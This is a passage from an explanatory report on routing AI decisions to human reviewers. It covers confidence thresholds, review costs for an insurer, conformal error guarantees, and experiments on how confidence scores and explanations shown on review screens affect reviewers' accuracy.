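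The second condition is redundant. If the most likely defect has a probability of at least 0.90, the other five have a combined probability of at most 0.10, so its lead over any of them is at least 0.80.

A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with only 14 reviews. But two errors are too few to set a threshold, and the next error might score 0.75. There is stronger evidence that the model was underconfident, because all 223 answers in the middle group were right although their average score was 0.80. Recalibrating the scores on separate images would probably move many of these answers above 0.90.

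Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya describe both settings as deliberately cautious and not optimised, and recommend recalibration before real use. Caution might also be more useful in a factory with poor lighting or a dirty lens. When the researchers added mild blur, noise and changes in brightness to the images, accuracy fell to 87.8%, and stronger distortion reduced it to 38.5%. Whether the threshold would help there depends on how many of the extra errors also score below 0.90.

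### A cost formula that counts errors twice

An explicit cost formula can also mislead an organisation. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied which answers a content moderation system should send to human reviewers. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers.

In their system, a language model decides whether a text or video falls into a category such as hate or violence. It can answer yes or no, or reply that the evidence is insufficient or that the definition doesn't settle the case. A second, much simpler model then estimates how likely the answer is to be right. It uses the token probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the model gave one of the two inconclusive replies. Those replies can also help with routing, since cases with missing evidence should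 go to an experienced reviewer, while an unclear definition needs rewriting.

On English texts, this combined score had a higher ROC-AUC than any single measure based on token probabilities for all seven language models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.93. On short videos in 12 languages, the combined score did better for only three of nine models. The researchers had about 3,500 labelled training examples for the texts and about 800 for the videos, which may explain part of the difference.

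The researchers set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error and looked for the threshold with the lowest total cost. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, they reported costs of $38 with the combined score and $132 with the best single measure, compared with $127 for accepting every answer.

These savings are probably too large. If E is the cost of an error and R the cost of a review, the printed formula is

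cost = E × missed errors + (R − E) × caught errors + R × right answers reviewed

With perfect reviewers, the total cost should be

cost = E × missed errors + R × all reviews

The printed formula subtracts a further E for every error that a reviewer catches. Bachar and colleagues describe it as the cost relative to accepting every answer. Such a comparison should credit caught errors but leave out missed ones, which cost the same under both policies. The formula charges for missed errors as well as crediting caught ones, so it counts the saving from each caught error twice.

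The reported figures also support this. A perfect score would send every error to review and nothing else, which would cost 0.64 × $127, or about $81. Yet the reported costs of the combined score on the texts are lower, ranging from $38 to $77.

The study's accuracy figures for GPT-4o-mini make it possible to estimate the full cost. They imply that reviewers would have caught about 105 of the 150 errors with the combined score, and about 117 with the best single measure:

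| Method | Reviews | Errors caught | Reported cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single measure | 331 | 117 | $132 | $207 |
| Combined score | 148 | 105 | $38 | $118 |

The combined score is still far better than the single measure, but it saves only about $9, not $89, compared with having no reviewers. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewing saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed answers are wrong. The share that were wrong was 71% with the combined score and only 35% with the single measure.

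By counting errors twice, the printed formula also raises the threshold from the correct 0.36 to 0.68, assuming calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. An organisation that copied the formula would pay for many reviews that are not worth the expense.

The study's check on other cost ratios doesn't resolve the problem. At relative review prices of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9, the costs listed for GPT-4o-mini on the texts are 78, 38 and 178. For a fixed set of reviews, the cost can only rise with the price. The 38 seems to be the dollar figure from the main results, listed among figures in a different unit.

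### Errors with unequal costs

So far, a wrong refusal has cost the insurer as much as a wrong payment. Suppose instead that a wrong payment costs $200 and a wrong refusal costs $1,000, because customers complain, sue or leave. The insurer now needs a separate threshold for each answer.

Let p be the probability of fraud, A the cost of a wrong payment, B the cost of a wrong refusal, k the cost of a review and e the reviewer error rate. Paying without review costs pA on average. A reviewer may pay a fraudulent claim or refuse a genuine one, so reviewing costs k + e[pA + (1 − p)B]. Comparing the two gives the condition for paying automatically, and the same reasoning gives the condition for refusing:

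- pay without review if p < (k + eB) / [(1 − e)A + eB]
- refuse without review if 1 − p < (k + eA) / [(1 − e)B + eA]

On these figures, the insurer should pay automatically when the fraud probability is below 0.198 and refuse automatically when it is above 0.986. The confidence threshold is therefore about 0.80 for payments and 0.986 for refusals. With equal costs of $200, both formulas give 0.93 again.

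The threshold for payments falls because a reviewer might wrongly refuse a claim that is probably genuine, and that mistake has become expensive. At a fraud probability of 0.15, paying without review costs $30 on average, while reviewing costs about $41.

With these figures, a refusal scored 0.95 costs $50 on average without review and about $16 with it. The insurer would want a person to check all its high-scoring refusals, even where no law required it.

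Errors within a single document can also differ in seriousness. Lonkar points out that a misread letter in a description matters far less than a missing minus sign or a misplaced decimal point. He recommends separate error limits for critical items such as amounts and account numbers, because the average can look good even when these items contain errors.

Which cases are most worth reviewing also depends on the performance measure. Muric and Minton note that reviewing the cases with probabilities nearest 0.5 is most useful only if the goal is accuracy. If an organisation wants the best F1, which ignores correctly rejected cases, the ideal cut-off between "yes" and "no" is half the highest F1 it can reach. With a best F1 of 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, and the cases most worth reviewing shift towards 0.4.

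### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule may call for more reviews than the staff can do. The organisation should then rank its cases by how much each review would save:

value of a review = (1 − c − reviewer error rate) × error cost − review cost

Reviewing a claim scored 0.575 saves the insurer $71, while reviewing one scored 0.95 loses $4. If its staff can review only 2,000 claims a day, all 2,000 should come from the group scored 0.575, and the daily cost is $258,000. Each additional review saves $71, up to a total of 4,000 reviews a day. A new reviewer who handles six claims an hour would therefore save $426 an hour after wages.

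If salaried reviewers would otherwise be idle, an extra review costs the insurer nothing, so the score below which a review is worthwhile rises to 0.96. Reviewing a claim scored 0.95 then saves $2.

The first reviews are usually the most valuable. Muric and Minton applied their method to their own record-matching system and estimated that reviewing fewer than 3% of cases would give an F1 above 0.985, and that reviewing just under 5% would bring it close to 0.99. They had no correct answers to check against, so these estimates depend on their assumptions that the scores are calibrated and the reviewers make no mistakes.

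A fixed threshold can't keep the queue at a fixed length. In *The Differential Reasoning Router*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for the online furniture retailer Wayfair that decides whether a photograph meets the 11 rules for a product's main image. For each one, it chooses between a quick answer from a language model, a slower one with more reasoning, and a human reviewer. The researchers set the thresholds on past images so that under 20% would go to people, but on new images the share was 21.7%. At the insurer's volume, an extra 1.7 percentage points would mean 170 unplanned reviews a day.

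An organisation can avoid this by ranking each day's cases and reviewing only as many as its staff can handle. But then the same claim might be reviewed on a quiet day and not on a busy one, which would be hard to justify to the customer.

The Wayfair results also show how much careful selection improves accuracy. The quick answers were right on 68.0% of images and the slower ones on 69.3%. Human review raised accuracy to 82.8%, although this counts every reviewed image as correct. Sending the same share of images to review at random would have given about 76%. A simpler rule based on the language model's stated confidence reached 82.0% with 20.0% of images reviewed, so the more elaborate system gained little accuracy, though it used less reasoning.

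More computation was no substitute for a reviewer on the hardest images. The system's quick answers were right for 39.7% of the images it sent to people, and its slower answers were right for only 33.8%.

### Reviews that don't depend on the score

Some cases need a reviewer whatever their score, including those the law requires a person to decide and those in which a customer objects. An organisation should also review a random sample of high-scoring cases, since it would otherwise never see the errors among them.

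Reviewing a random sample of claims is cheap. If the insurer reviewed 1% of its 6,000 high-scoring claims each day, it would do 60 extra reviews. Each review costs $4 more than it saves, so the sample would cost a net $240 a day.

Compulsory reviews cost much more when staff time is short. Suppose the insurer's reviewers can handle 4,000 claims a day and a new law makes them check 1,500 high-scoring refusals. If the insurer hires more reviewers, its daily cost rises from $116,000 to $122,000, as calculated earlier. If it doesn't, 1,500 lower-scoring claims go unreviewed and the daily cost rises to $228,500. An organisation in this position should set aside time for the compulsory cases first, then use the remaining time to set the threshold for the others.

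### Why the riskiest case may not come first

A doubtful case can be a poor use of a reviewer's time if the reviewer is also likely to get it wrong. In the earlier example, the insurer's reviewers were right on 60% of claims that rest on foreign hospital records and on 95% of one kind of motor claim. Reviewing a hospital claim scored 0.55 saves (0.45 − 0.40) × $200 − $6, or $4. The automated decision on a motor claim of that kind scored 0.70 is less likely to be wrong, but reviewing it saves $44.

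Reviews also differ in length. When time is short, the insurer should rank claims by the saving per minute of review.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, make a similar argument about written answers from language models. They rank each answer by

value = risk × repairability × severity / review cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Repairability, from 0 to 1, reflects how clearly the available evidence points to a correction. A wrong number gets 1 if a reviewer can look up the correct one in a table. An answer that overstates the scope of a finding gets 0.09, because the evidence may reveal the problem without pointing to one right wording.

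The researchers tested the idea on 720 answers about company accounts and scientific claims, after inserting an error into half of them. Reviewers could check 144 answers. Ranking by risk alone selected about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by value selected 144. But the evidence contained a clear correction for only about 43 of the errors selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by value.

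This comparison was partly bound to favour ranking by value, because Park and colleagues set the repairability values by hand for each type of error, and whether an error counted as repaired also depended largely on its type. The advantage disappeared when they made the values less distinct by raising the two numbers behind each one by up to 0.2. No human reviewers took part. Ranking by value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many of them had no clear correction.

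The measure leaves out the benefit of stopping an answer that the reviewer can't correct. A reviewer who withholds a misleading letter from a customer has prevented harm, even without knowing what the letter should have said. Repairability also matters less when only two answers are possible, because a reviewer who knows that "pay" is wrong also knows that "refuse" is right. The argument is more useful for reports and letters, where a reviewer can find a mistake without knowing how to correct it.

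### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold can meet its target on the cases used to choose it but miss it on new ones, as happened in Alves and Vermeersch's test. A *finite-sample guarantee* protects against this by requiring a safety margin that shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows.

*Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one way to get such a guarantee. An organisation can use it to limit the share of all its cases that are both wrong and unreviewed. It takes n labelled cases, counts the number w that are wrong and score at or above a given threshold, and chooses the lowest threshold for which

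(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 in the numerator treats the next case as if it were an error. Suppose the insurer sets a limit of 4%, and the true rate at a threshold of 0.93 is 3%. In a sample of 1,000 labelled claims, the insurer would expect 30 such errors, and 31/1,001 is about 3.1%, so the threshold passes. With 50 labelled claims, the threshold passes if there is one error but fails if there are two, so it would fail in nearly half of all samples. With 20, even a sample without errors gives 1/21, or 4.8%, so every claim would have to go to review.

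The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples, so any one sample can still produce a threshold with a higher error rate. The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all claims, and 3% of all the insurer's claims is equal to 5% of those it settles without review.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a stronger guarantee for language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. The user chooses a minimum rate of agreement with people and a small acceptable chance that the method will miss it. The method starts from a strict confidence threshold and lowers it in steps, calculating an upper bound on the disagreement rate among the accepted judgments at each step. It stops when the bound exceeds the disagreement rate the user allows. If a cheap model isn't confident enough, a stronger one takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the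 system gives no judgment. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases.

The insurer can use the same kind of bound. Its cost rule allows an error rate of up to 7% among unreviewed claims. If adjusters check 600 high-scoring claims and find 30 errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 6.7%. If they check 60 and find three, the observed rate is still 5%, but the bound is about 12%, which is too high to leave those claims unreviewed.

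A sample with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. According to a standard formula that Lonkar derives, the 95% upper bound after n cases without an error is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The defect prototype accepted 33 steel images without error, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for accepted images is 8.7%. Showing with the same confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases in a row without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

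These guarantees leave several problems unsolved. If the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, the method may meet the limit only by sending every case to a reviewer. The guarantee also applies to all cases together, so the insurer's travel claims could have a 15% error rate while the overall rate met its target. Jung and colleagues' guarantee is about agreement with people, who may be wrong.

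The guarantee mainly assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones and that chance alone determined which cases ended up in the sample. The exact bounds also require the cases to be independent of each other. Lonkar warns that invoices based on one supplier's template are likely to fail together, so 2,995 invoices from ten suppliers provide much weaker evidence than the formula implies. A hailstorm that brings in thousands of unusual motor claims would break the first assumption, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The confidence scores might look the same as before, and the insurer would discover the problem only by checking recently settled claims.

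## Showing confidence and explanations to the reviewer

The organisation has to decide what to show a reviewer besides the case itself. It can show the model's answer, the confidence score, an explanation, or only a message that the model has deferred. It can also withhold some of this until the reviewer has made a first decision. The people in the experiments below could all accept or reject the model's answer, unlike a customer who can only read about a decision.

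### Agreement, confidence and accuracy

A display can affect how often reviewers agree with the model, how confident they are in their own decisions, and how often they are right. A change in one of these says little about the others. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model is right on a share m of the cases. If a new display makes reviewers accept its answers more often, by x percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, their accuracy changes by

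mx − (1 − m)x = (2m − 1)x

Reviewers who agree with the model 10 percentage points more often can become more accurate without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In the insurer's queue, where the model is right on 57.5% of claims, the extra agreement would add only 1.5 points of accuracy. If reviewers saw all the insurer's claims, on which the model is right 80% of the time, it would add 6 points.

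In the early experiments reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted incomes with a model's help. Showing them the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but it did not make their decisions more accurate, possibly because they knew little that the model didn't and so couldn't correct its mistakes. Charts of how much each piece of information had contributed to the prediction did not help them judge when to trust the model.

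Gagan Bansal and colleagues reached a similar result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Explanations made people more willing to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong, but did not improve their accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment with about 300 people. Those who saw an AI's answer were slightly more confident than those who worked alone, but adding an explanation did not raise their confidence further.

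### Telling the reviewer that the model deferred

In those experiments, people saw the model's advice on every case, not just the doubtful ones that go to a review queue. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues studied what to tell people about doubtful cases. Their photographs came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and many showed no animal. A model sorted the photographs and deferred the doubtful ones to people.

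The researchers recruited 198 people online to say whether there was an animal in each of 80 deferred photographs. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four displays:

| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 58.4% |
| Photograph and a message that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| Photograph and the model's answer | about 56% |
| Photograph, message and answer | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The message improved accuracy, and the model's answer reduced it. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but did not measure how long people spent on each one.

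Seeing the model's answers did harm because wrong answers lowered accuracy more (8.7 percentage points) than right answers raised it (5.1 points). Even without seeing the model's answers, people agreed with 69.6% of the right ones but only 44.9% of the wrong ones, so a wrong answer could mislead more people than a right one could correct. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure. Seeing the model's answer raised agreement by 11.6 points for less confident judgments and 4.5 points for more confident ones.

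Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern will hold for other kinds of data or for more expert reviewers. They gave the test to two people who work with the Serengeti photographs, and both did better with the deferral message, although the other effects differed somewhat. Two people are far too few to settle the matter. Still, adding the message takes almost no effort, so an organisation can try it.

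### Showing the confidence score

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI's stated certainty. They asked 208 online participants to assess eight claims each, such as the claim that a windmill may never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research, and they could open the two documents the AI had based it on.

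The participants used 63% of the AI's verdicts when its certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was lower. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right on half of the claims in each group. The participants couldn't have known this, and following a score makes sense if it usually separates right answers from wrong ones. But people evidently also follow a score that doesn't separate them. The participants were better at judging the verdicts themselves, using 73% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones.

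The percentage was also easy to misread. The AI judged the windmill claim false with 31% certainty. That figure came from entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A reviewer could mistake it for the probability that the verdict was right, but in that case the claim would more likely have been true, and the AI should have answered "true". An organisation should convert such a number into a calibrated confidence score before showing it to reviewers, or leave it out.

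Confidence scores from different models are also hard to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 games. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems before giving its final answer. The teams drew on 16 systems by different developers, so a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When the players and the AI systems disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence score worked little better than chance.

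One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. Confidence scores were the reason for only 2.2% of these decisions (at most about 30), and the teams were right in 52.3% of those cases. If an insurer puts two models' scores side by side, it should calibrate each model's scores first.

A good confidence score may also be more useful for routing cases than for showing to the reviewer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, all of which involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. People working alone solved 24.6%. Those who saw an AI's answer, which was right on six of the ten puzzles, solved between 53.5% and 60.5% across the different displays. The display with the AI's probability for every option had the highest figure, but the differences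 between displays could be due to chance.

Cohen and colleagues then calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the AI had settled the puzzles where its best option was well ahead of the next, and the people who saw the probabilities had answered the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people answered every puzzle. The researchers devised this rule after the experiment and applied it to answers they already had, so its advantage might be smaller in practice.

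### Explanations that add confidence but not accuracy

In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer itself. Twenty-seven people solved up to 16 of the same kind of puzzle in three steps. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a written argument or a picture marking the areas that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each step:

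| Step | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they then saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. An organisation that asked its reviewers how confident they were would conclude that the explanations had worked. The rise in confidence was small, however, and some of it may have come from having another chance to think, because everyone saw the steps in the same order.

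Reviewers can also agree with a model more often without becoming more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people each predicted either whether a person earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

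Accuracy was about the same with all four displays. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the moderately persuasive style was less certain, and the extremely persuasive style had an even smaller effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. People also decided much more slowly with extremely persuasive explanations, even though the researchers started timing only after the whole text had appeared.

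The model was right on roughly seven cases in ten, so following it more often in all cases should have raised accuracy. A later analysis suggests that accuracy didn't rise because people in some groups became less selective. Explanations raised their agreement with the model's wrong predictions at least as much as with its right ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the result on overall agreement. It also doesn't show that persuasive language was the cause, since the neutral explanations raised agreement most.

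Explanations had less effect in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. A third of the participants saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, a third saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage. The groups used the AI's verdicts about equally often, and their confidence in their own decisions did not differ detectably. However, participants who had no explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%) than those who had one (55% to 57%).

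### When an explanation can help

Cohen and colleagues found a clear benefit when they moved from visual puzzles to logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 people into four groups and gave each person ten questions. The AI was again right on six of them:

| Display | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
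| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the AI's explanation accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's own 60% accuracy. But on the visual puzzles, people who read the explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers.

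The two tasks differ in how easily someone can check an explanation. For a logic question, a reader can compare each step of the argument with the text on the screen. A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check, because the reader has to find the shapes it describes and work out the rule again. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. The AI systems also differed between the tasks, and only 20 people saw each display. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so one may be a copying mistake.

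An explanation saves a reviewer work only if checking it is easier than deciding the case from scratch. Suppose the insurer's model refuses a claim because the repair invoice is dated before the accident. The reviewer can compare the two dates in seconds. If the explanation is that the claim "resembles earlier fraudulent claims", the reviewer has to investigate the whole file to find out whether the resemblance matters, and may well accept the refusal without doing so.

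The check also has to pass right answers more often than wrong ones. If a claim has a confidence of 0.575, and explanations look sound for 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, then a sound-looking explanation doesn't change the probability that the answer is right, however convincing it is. If explanations instead pass a quick check for 95% of right answers but only 50% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.50, which raises the probability from 57.5% to 72%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.50, which lowers the probability to 12%.

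*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility* (whether people find it coherent and understandable) from its *faithfulness* (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer) and its *utility* (whether it helps people achieve their goal). A plausible explanation may be unfaithful and hide the real reason for an error. But an unfaithful explanation can still be useful to a reviewer if it points to evidence that settles the case. For example, an explanation that cites the invoice date can help the reviewer decide whether that date is a reason to refuse the claim, even if the model relied on something else.

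Participants in the fact-checking experiment also used the evidence most, citing it as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, compared with 51.8% for the explanation and 31.0% for the AI's certainty. Almost everyone opened at least one document. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed only 10% to 28% of links to sources. The researchers think people looked at sources more in this experiment because the documents were on the same screen, although participants may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions.

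Access to evidence may explain why the type of explanation mattered so little in that experiment, but evidence can also mislead. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An insurer should therefore show who wrote a document as well as what it says.

Gor and colleagues also found that teams in the quiz tournament abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the researchers did not assign the explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may also have been better or had easier questions. Players tended to choose explanations with quotations or wording similar to the question, although the coherence of the reasoning was a better guide to whether the answer was right. A quotation on a review screen should therefore link to the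 passage it comes from, so that the reviewer can check whether the passage supports the answer.

### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

An explanation can also describe the model's general faults instead of its reasons for a particular decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed people a chart of how strongly an AI favoured one ethnic group over another. Forty-eight Americans without legal training decided whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with the AI's recommendation, and some with both the recommendation and the chart.

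Accuracy was close to 60% in all three conditions, and the participants' confidence hardly changed. They agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was unlikely to improve in any case, because the researchers had set the recommendations to be right half the time and generated the charts from random numbers.

The main result concerns fairness. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between accuracy on black and white candidates, and between accuracy on men and women, ignoring which group did better. Both gaps shrank. But the number of decisions also doubled from one condition to the next, and a gap based on few decisions will be large by chance alone. If a participant is right 60% of the time for every group, the expected gap is about as large as the ones they measured:

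| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

The researchers say that a simulation before the study showed no significant problem with the unequal numbers. But going by the figures in the last column, a participant with no bias would have appeared to become much fairer just by making more decisions.

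Daish and colleagues also report that a larger share of decisions to deny parole was correct with the chart (62.8%) than without any AI (45.3%). The second figure is puzzling because half the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time overall should be right on more than half of their denials. The low average may come from participants who denied parole to very few of the eight candidates. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add such a chart to a review screen, especially as participants found the system harder to use with it.

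### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Some designs ask reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer, so that it can't sway their initial judgment. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think for themselves in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an answer and an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least.

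In Gor and colleagues' tournament, quiz teams always answered before seeing the answers of two AI systems. Their initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the AI systems at random would have given 59.4%, and picking the better one for each question 77.6%. Teams replaced a right answer with an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. No comparison group saw the AI answers immediately, so the results don't show how much answering first contributed.

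Deciding first can also make people reluctant to change a wrong answer. When one of two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. In Cohen and colleagues' three-step experiment, each extra point of confidence in the first answer reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by 42%. Participants rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5 on average but got 63% of the puzzles wrong, so their confidence was a poor reason to keep an answer.

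An organisation can also choose never to show reviewers the model's answer. The best policy in the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues rarely showed radiologists the AI's prediction. Whether the insurer should do the same depends on what reviewers do when they disagree with the model. If they are right on 96% of the 4,000 claims in the queue, whether or not the model is right, they will disagree with it on 1,724. The reviewers will be right on 1,632 of these and the model on the other 92.

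Suppose the insurer shows the model's answer after the first decision, and reviewers correct half of the 92 errors where the model disagrees with them. The gain disappears if they also abandon 46 (2.8%) of the 1,632 right answers where it disagrees. The insurer would also pay for the extra time. Showing the answer can't reveal the other 68 errors in the queue, because the model agrees with the reviewer on those claims. The answer would be more useful to less accurate reviewers. At 80% accuracy, they would disagree with the model on 1,820 claims, and the model would be right on 460 of them.

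### Why the review queue is different

Reviewers who practise on ordinary cases may learn to trust a model too much on the cases it defers. Bondi and colleagues gave their participants ten practice photographs, and the model was right on nine of them. It was right on only half the deferred photographs, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Participants therefore had good reason to overtrust the model. New employees at the insurer could also learn to overtrust its model if they train on a random sample of claims.

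People were also less accurate on the deferred photographs. In the data the researchers used to set up the deferral rule, individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of photographs and the model on 97.2%. Participants working without help were right on only 58.4% of the deferred photographs. The volunteers and participants were different people, so the figures are not directly comparable, but testing people on ordinary cases would clearly have been a poor way to predict their accuracy on deferred ones.

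Even the best display may depend on how often the model is right. If the effects from the photographs held elsewhere, showing the model's answer would change accuracy by

5.1m − 8.7(1 − m)

percentage points. This is positive only if m is above 63%. In the insurer's queue, where m is 57.5%, showing the answer would lower accuracy by about 0.8 points. Across all its claims, where m is 80%, it would raise accuracy by 2.3 points. An insurer that tested its screen on ordinary claims could therefore adopt a display that does harm in the queue. The insurer shouldn't rely on the exact figures, since the effects on insurance claims would be different and might also change with the difficulty of the claim.

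The confidence score is also less useful in a review queue. Every claim below the insurer's threshold has the same score, 0.575, so reviewers learn from it only that the model deferred. Most organisations have more varied scores, but a threshold still removes the highest ones, which leaves reviewers a narrower range to learn from.

Reviewers may also learn to distrust the model if they see it fail on 42.5% of the claims they review. If a new law then adds high-scoring refusals to the queue, reviewers may overrule too many of them, even though the model is right on 95%. Telling reviewers that the model was unsure about these claims would be false, so the screen needs a different message, such as that the law requires a person to decide.

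Insurance reviewers also rarely learn the right answer as quickly as participants in these experiments. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each decision whether they had been right. When two AI systems disagreed, the quiz teams chose correctly 27% of the time at first and 75% after practice. A display that works over 20 experimental cases also may not work for a tired reviewer on the fortieth claim of the day.

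### Two review screens for one claim

Suppose a customer reports that she hit a gatepost on 14 May. The repair invoice is dated 12 May, and the model refuses the claim with a confidence of 0.575. Her letter says that the garage typed the wrong date, and she has enclosed a photograph of the damage and the garage's booking for 15 May. The right answer is to pay. The insurer could present the claim in either of these ways:

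| Element | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | "Refuse: 57.5% confidence" | "The system could not settle this claim reliably. Please decide it." |
| Documents | Behind a link | Open, with the customer's letter first |
| Explanation | "The documents strongly suggest that this claim is not genuine." | After a first decision: "Invoice dated 12 May; accident reported on 14 May", with links to both dates |
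| Model's answer | Shown from the start | Not shown |
| Buttons | "Confirm", or "Change" with a manager's approval | "Pay", "Refuse" or "Ask for more information" |

A reviewer using Screen A can finish the claim without reading the letter. The explanation sounds certain, although the model is barely more likely to be right than wrong, and it gives the reviewer nothing specific to check. Having to get a manager's approval also discourages the reviewer from overruling the model.

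Screen B starts with the deferral message because that display worked best in the photograph experiment. It leaves out the confidence score, which is the same for every deferred claim. The documents are open because people are more likely to read evidence already in front of them. The letter comes first because it contains information the model may have misjudged.

The reviewer makes a first decision before seeing the note about the dates. This makes the note less likely to determine how they read the file, and it gives the insurer a record of how accurate its reviewers are without the model's help. If the reviewer missed the mismatch, the note then alerts them to it. The note contains two facts that the reviewer can check in seconds, with no conclusion drawn from them. In this case, the letter and the booking explain the mismatch, so a reviewer who has already decided to pay has no reason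 to change the decision.

Screen B leaves out the model's answer because accurate reviewers would gain little from seeing it. But the note still hints at a refusal, which could lead some reviewers to abandon a right answer. The extra step also takes time, and no experiment described here tested this combination.

The insurer should therefore assign deferred claims to the two screens at random and have experienced adjusters determine the correct decisions without seeing which screen the reviewer used. If reviewers are right about 95% of the time, roughly 950 claims per screen would be enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within two percentage points. A third group of reviewers, who see only the documents and the deferral message, would show whether the note is worth including.

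## Reporting confidence and reasons to people outside the process

A decision report goes to people who took no part in the decision. Most of them never see the case file or the reviewer's screen, so they have to judge the decision largely from the report. What they need depends on what they have to do next:

| Reader | Has to decide | Needs from the report | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
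| Person affected | Whether to accept, correct something or object | The result, every sufficient reason, who decided, how to object | "95% confidence" is the strength of the case against me |
| Manager | Whether the process works | Error rates for each type of case | A good average means good results for everyone |
| Auditor | Whether the organisation followed its own rules | Inputs, model version, scores, threshold, the reviewer's findings | An ensemble's average score means that the models agreed |
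| Court | Whether someone acted lawfully and carefully | Evidence about this case, error rates for similar ones | A careful person would have agreed with the AI |

### What a score of 0.95 leaves out

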